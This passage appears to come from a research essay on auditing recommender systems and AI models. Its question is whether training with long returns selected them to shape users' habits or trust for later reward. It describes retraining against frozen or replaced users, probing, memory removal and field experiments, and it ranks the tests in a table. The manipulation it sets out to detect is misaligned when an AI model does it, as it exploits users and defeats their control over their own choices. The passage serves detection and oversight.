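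Replacing a user also discards what the system has learned about her. If it has spent a session discovering that she likes cooking, that knowledge doesn't help with the gardener who replaces her. So if a behaviour becomes less common under replacement, training may have selected it for gathering information rather than for shaping users. In a simulation, the developer can separate the two explanations by replacing each user with an untaught double, who has the same tastes but the original learning state. The system's knowledge of cooking is still useful with the double, but the double lacks the habit the system taught. If the system was shaping users, the striking item should therefore disappear during training while questions about tastes survive.

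With real people, the best available substitute is someone with similar recorded tastes and little experience of the system. The match will be imperfect, and the most suitable substitutes may be unusual in other ways. Even with perfect matches, swapping users only between sessions would miss shaping that increases reward within a single session. Detecting that would also require swaps between turns.

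An auditor who can't retrain the system could swap users and watch how the finished policy reacts, but this wouldn't show whether the policy had learned to shape users. A recommender that has learned to show everyone striking items will keep showing them after the swap, whether or not they work on the new person. If its behaviour does change, it may only be reacting to the new person's responses. Khan and colleagues' test, in which the learner suddenly stopped updating, was hard to interpret for the same reason.

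### Looking for present reward given up

An auditor can get some evidence without retraining the system by asking the company to replace the system's choice, in a small, random share of sessions, with the one that has the highest expected immediate reward. In the habit example, the system's own choice should produce 2 minutes less than the replacement in the current session and 2.5 minutes more in the next. With a standard deviation of 20 minutes, about 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect both differences.

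Such a pattern has several possible causes besides shaping:

- **Exploration.** The system may be trying an item to find out how people respond. This should become rarer as data accumulate.
- **Information about the user.** The system may be finding out what she likes. Giving it the answer in advance should make the behaviour less common.
- **Saving for later.** The system may be holding back a good video for tomorrow. The later gain would then come from the saved video, so it should disappear if the post-period offers everyone the same items.
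- **Imposed rules.** The company may require a varied feed for legal or commercial reasons. An auditor can find this out from the system's instructions and code.

Ruling these out strengthens the case, although the sacrifice could still be an error that happens to benefit the system. A developer can test this further by increasing how much immediate reward the system gives up when it chooses the item. With two sessions, a discount factor of 0.9 and no bonus for variety, a system trained on learners should keep choosing the item until the immediate sacrifice exceeds 2.25 minutes, whereas one trained on frozen users should stop as soon as there is any sacrifice. The system has to be retrained for each size of sacrifice, since a finished policy may keep making its old choices however much reward it gives up. The largest sacrifice at which the retrained system still chooses the item is an estimate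 of how much reward it gets from the user's learning.

The absence of a sacrifice proves little, since shaping can also pay off immediately.

### Removing the memory

If a system steers different people differently, removing its records of past sessions while leaving the return unchanged should make its behaviour more uniform across people. For a fair comparison, the developer should retrain the system without the records, because deleting them from a trained system gives it inputs that did not occur in training, and this alone may make it behave oddly.

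Garcia Segura and colleagues' control experiment did not separate the effect of the shaper's long return from that of its lasting record. A full test would train four versions of the shaper, with a short or long return and with or without a lasting record. If the version with a long return and no lasting record still led its opponent into exploitation, the long return would be enough to produce some shaping.

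In the earlier example of an app where half the users form habits, removing the system's memory would double the number of people who see the striking items, because the system could no longer reserve those items for the users who form habits. An auditor might expect the number to fall instead.

Memory also has harmless uses. A recommender without it can't track which users like cooking, so its suggestions get worse and retention may fall. A drop in retention after removing memory is therefore not evidence of shaping. It is more useful to compare the specific choices that a field experiment has already linked to what users learn.

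### Looking inside the network

A trained network turns its inputs into internal numbers before choosing an action. An auditor with access to these numbers can fit a simple formula, called a probe, to predict a user's learning state from them. In a simulation, the auditor can compare the probe's predictions with the true value of $Q$. With real people, the auditor would need an outside measure, such as asking users how much they trust the assistant. The probe should also work on people whose data the auditor did not use to fit it.

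A successful probe shows that the network carries information about the learning state, but this may be because the input already includes recent visits, and their number predicts habit strength. The auditor can check whether the probe does better than a formula that uses only the visible history. Even if the probe does better, an assistant might represent a user's trust just to decide how much evidence to include in an answer. The auditor can also run the same probe on a system trained with frozen users. If it works equally well there, the representation doesn't depend on an incentive to change people.

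In a more demanding test, the auditor changes the system's internal numbers to see whether they affect its choices. The auditor might shift them towards the pattern for a weak habit and check whether the system shows more striking items. If it does, the system uses information about habit strength to choose items, but perhaps only because it has found that people with weak habits respond differently today.

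Probe evidence can mislead in both directions, as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries show. Where the adversary received an estimate of the person's learning state as an input, a probe would have found that state even before training. In the key-pressing task, the adversary increased people's errors without any such information. Likewise, the best policy in the habit example shows the striking item at every level of $Q$, so a network can learn that policy without representing $Q$.

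### Joining the evidence

Retraining on simulated users can show why training favours a choice, and a field experiment can show what real people learn from it. To connect the two, a company could first train several recommenders on single-session returns and several on month-long returns, a comparison missing from the deployment studies. It would then give each version to a random group of new users for three months, and afterwards move all of them to the same separate system without personalisation.

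If the longer return led to shaping, the two sets of users should differ in that final period in a way that raised the monthly return. The developer would still need the simulation to find out whether training selected the choices that caused this difference because of what they taught people. The developer would set the simulated users' learning rate from the field results and check whether the choices disappear when those users are frozen or replaced by untaught doubles. An experiment like this would be expensive, but a large company already has most of the necessary equipment.

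### Who could run the tests

An outsider with only ordinary accounts can run a field experiment on what users learn, even though she can't see the reward or the training. She can recruit people, randomly assign them to different assistants for a month, then give everyone the same assistant and measure how much they trust it. However, she would struggle to recruit enough people to detect a small effect.

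An auditor here means someone who can read the company's records and code, examine the finished network and ask for small random changes to the live service. The easiest place for her to start is the training setup. She can check whether the return extends beyond one session, whether the data link one person's sessions, whether the reward includes forecasts of later behaviour, and whether anyone has chosen between versions by retention. If none of these is true, and the company doesn't keep retraining the system on its own users' responses, training has little opportunity to select for shaping across sessions. A developer can also screen the training method with a small artificial game, such as the unit test for hidden incentives.

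Only the developer can retrain the system. An outside body could request retraining runs and inspect the results, but it would have to supervise the runs or trust that the developer had tuned both versions equally well. The tests below are ranked by how directly they address whether training selected a choice because of what it taught users. Field experiments therefore rank low, although they provide the best evidence about real people.

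| Rank | Test | Result that shaping predicts | Main reason for caution | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrain on frozen users with matched learning states | The steering choice becomes rarer or disappears | Real people may not learn like the simulated ones | Developer |
| 2 | Vary how fast users learn | The choice appears only above a certain speed | Faster learners may differ in other ways | Developer |
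| 3 | Replace users with untaught doubles during training | The choice disappears, while questions about tastes remain | Real people have no exact doubles | Developer |
| 4 | Vary only the credit window | The choice appears once the window covers the later gain | A longer window also rewards other delayed benefits | Developer |
| 5 | Look for present reward given up | A loss now and a gain after the user has learned | Exploration, information-gathering and saved content | Auditor |
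| 6 | Remove the system's memory | Steering becomes more uniform or stops | Memory also supports ordinary personalisation | Developer to retrain, auditor for a rough version |
| 7 | Probe the network for the learning state | The state is readable and affects the choice | Tracking a user is different from changing her | Auditor |
| 8 | Give all groups the same system after different treatments | The groups still differ | The learning may be incidental | Outsider on a small scale, auditor on a large one |
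| 9 | Observe a change in users or higher retention | Users change or return more often | Better service and outside events do the same | Outsider |
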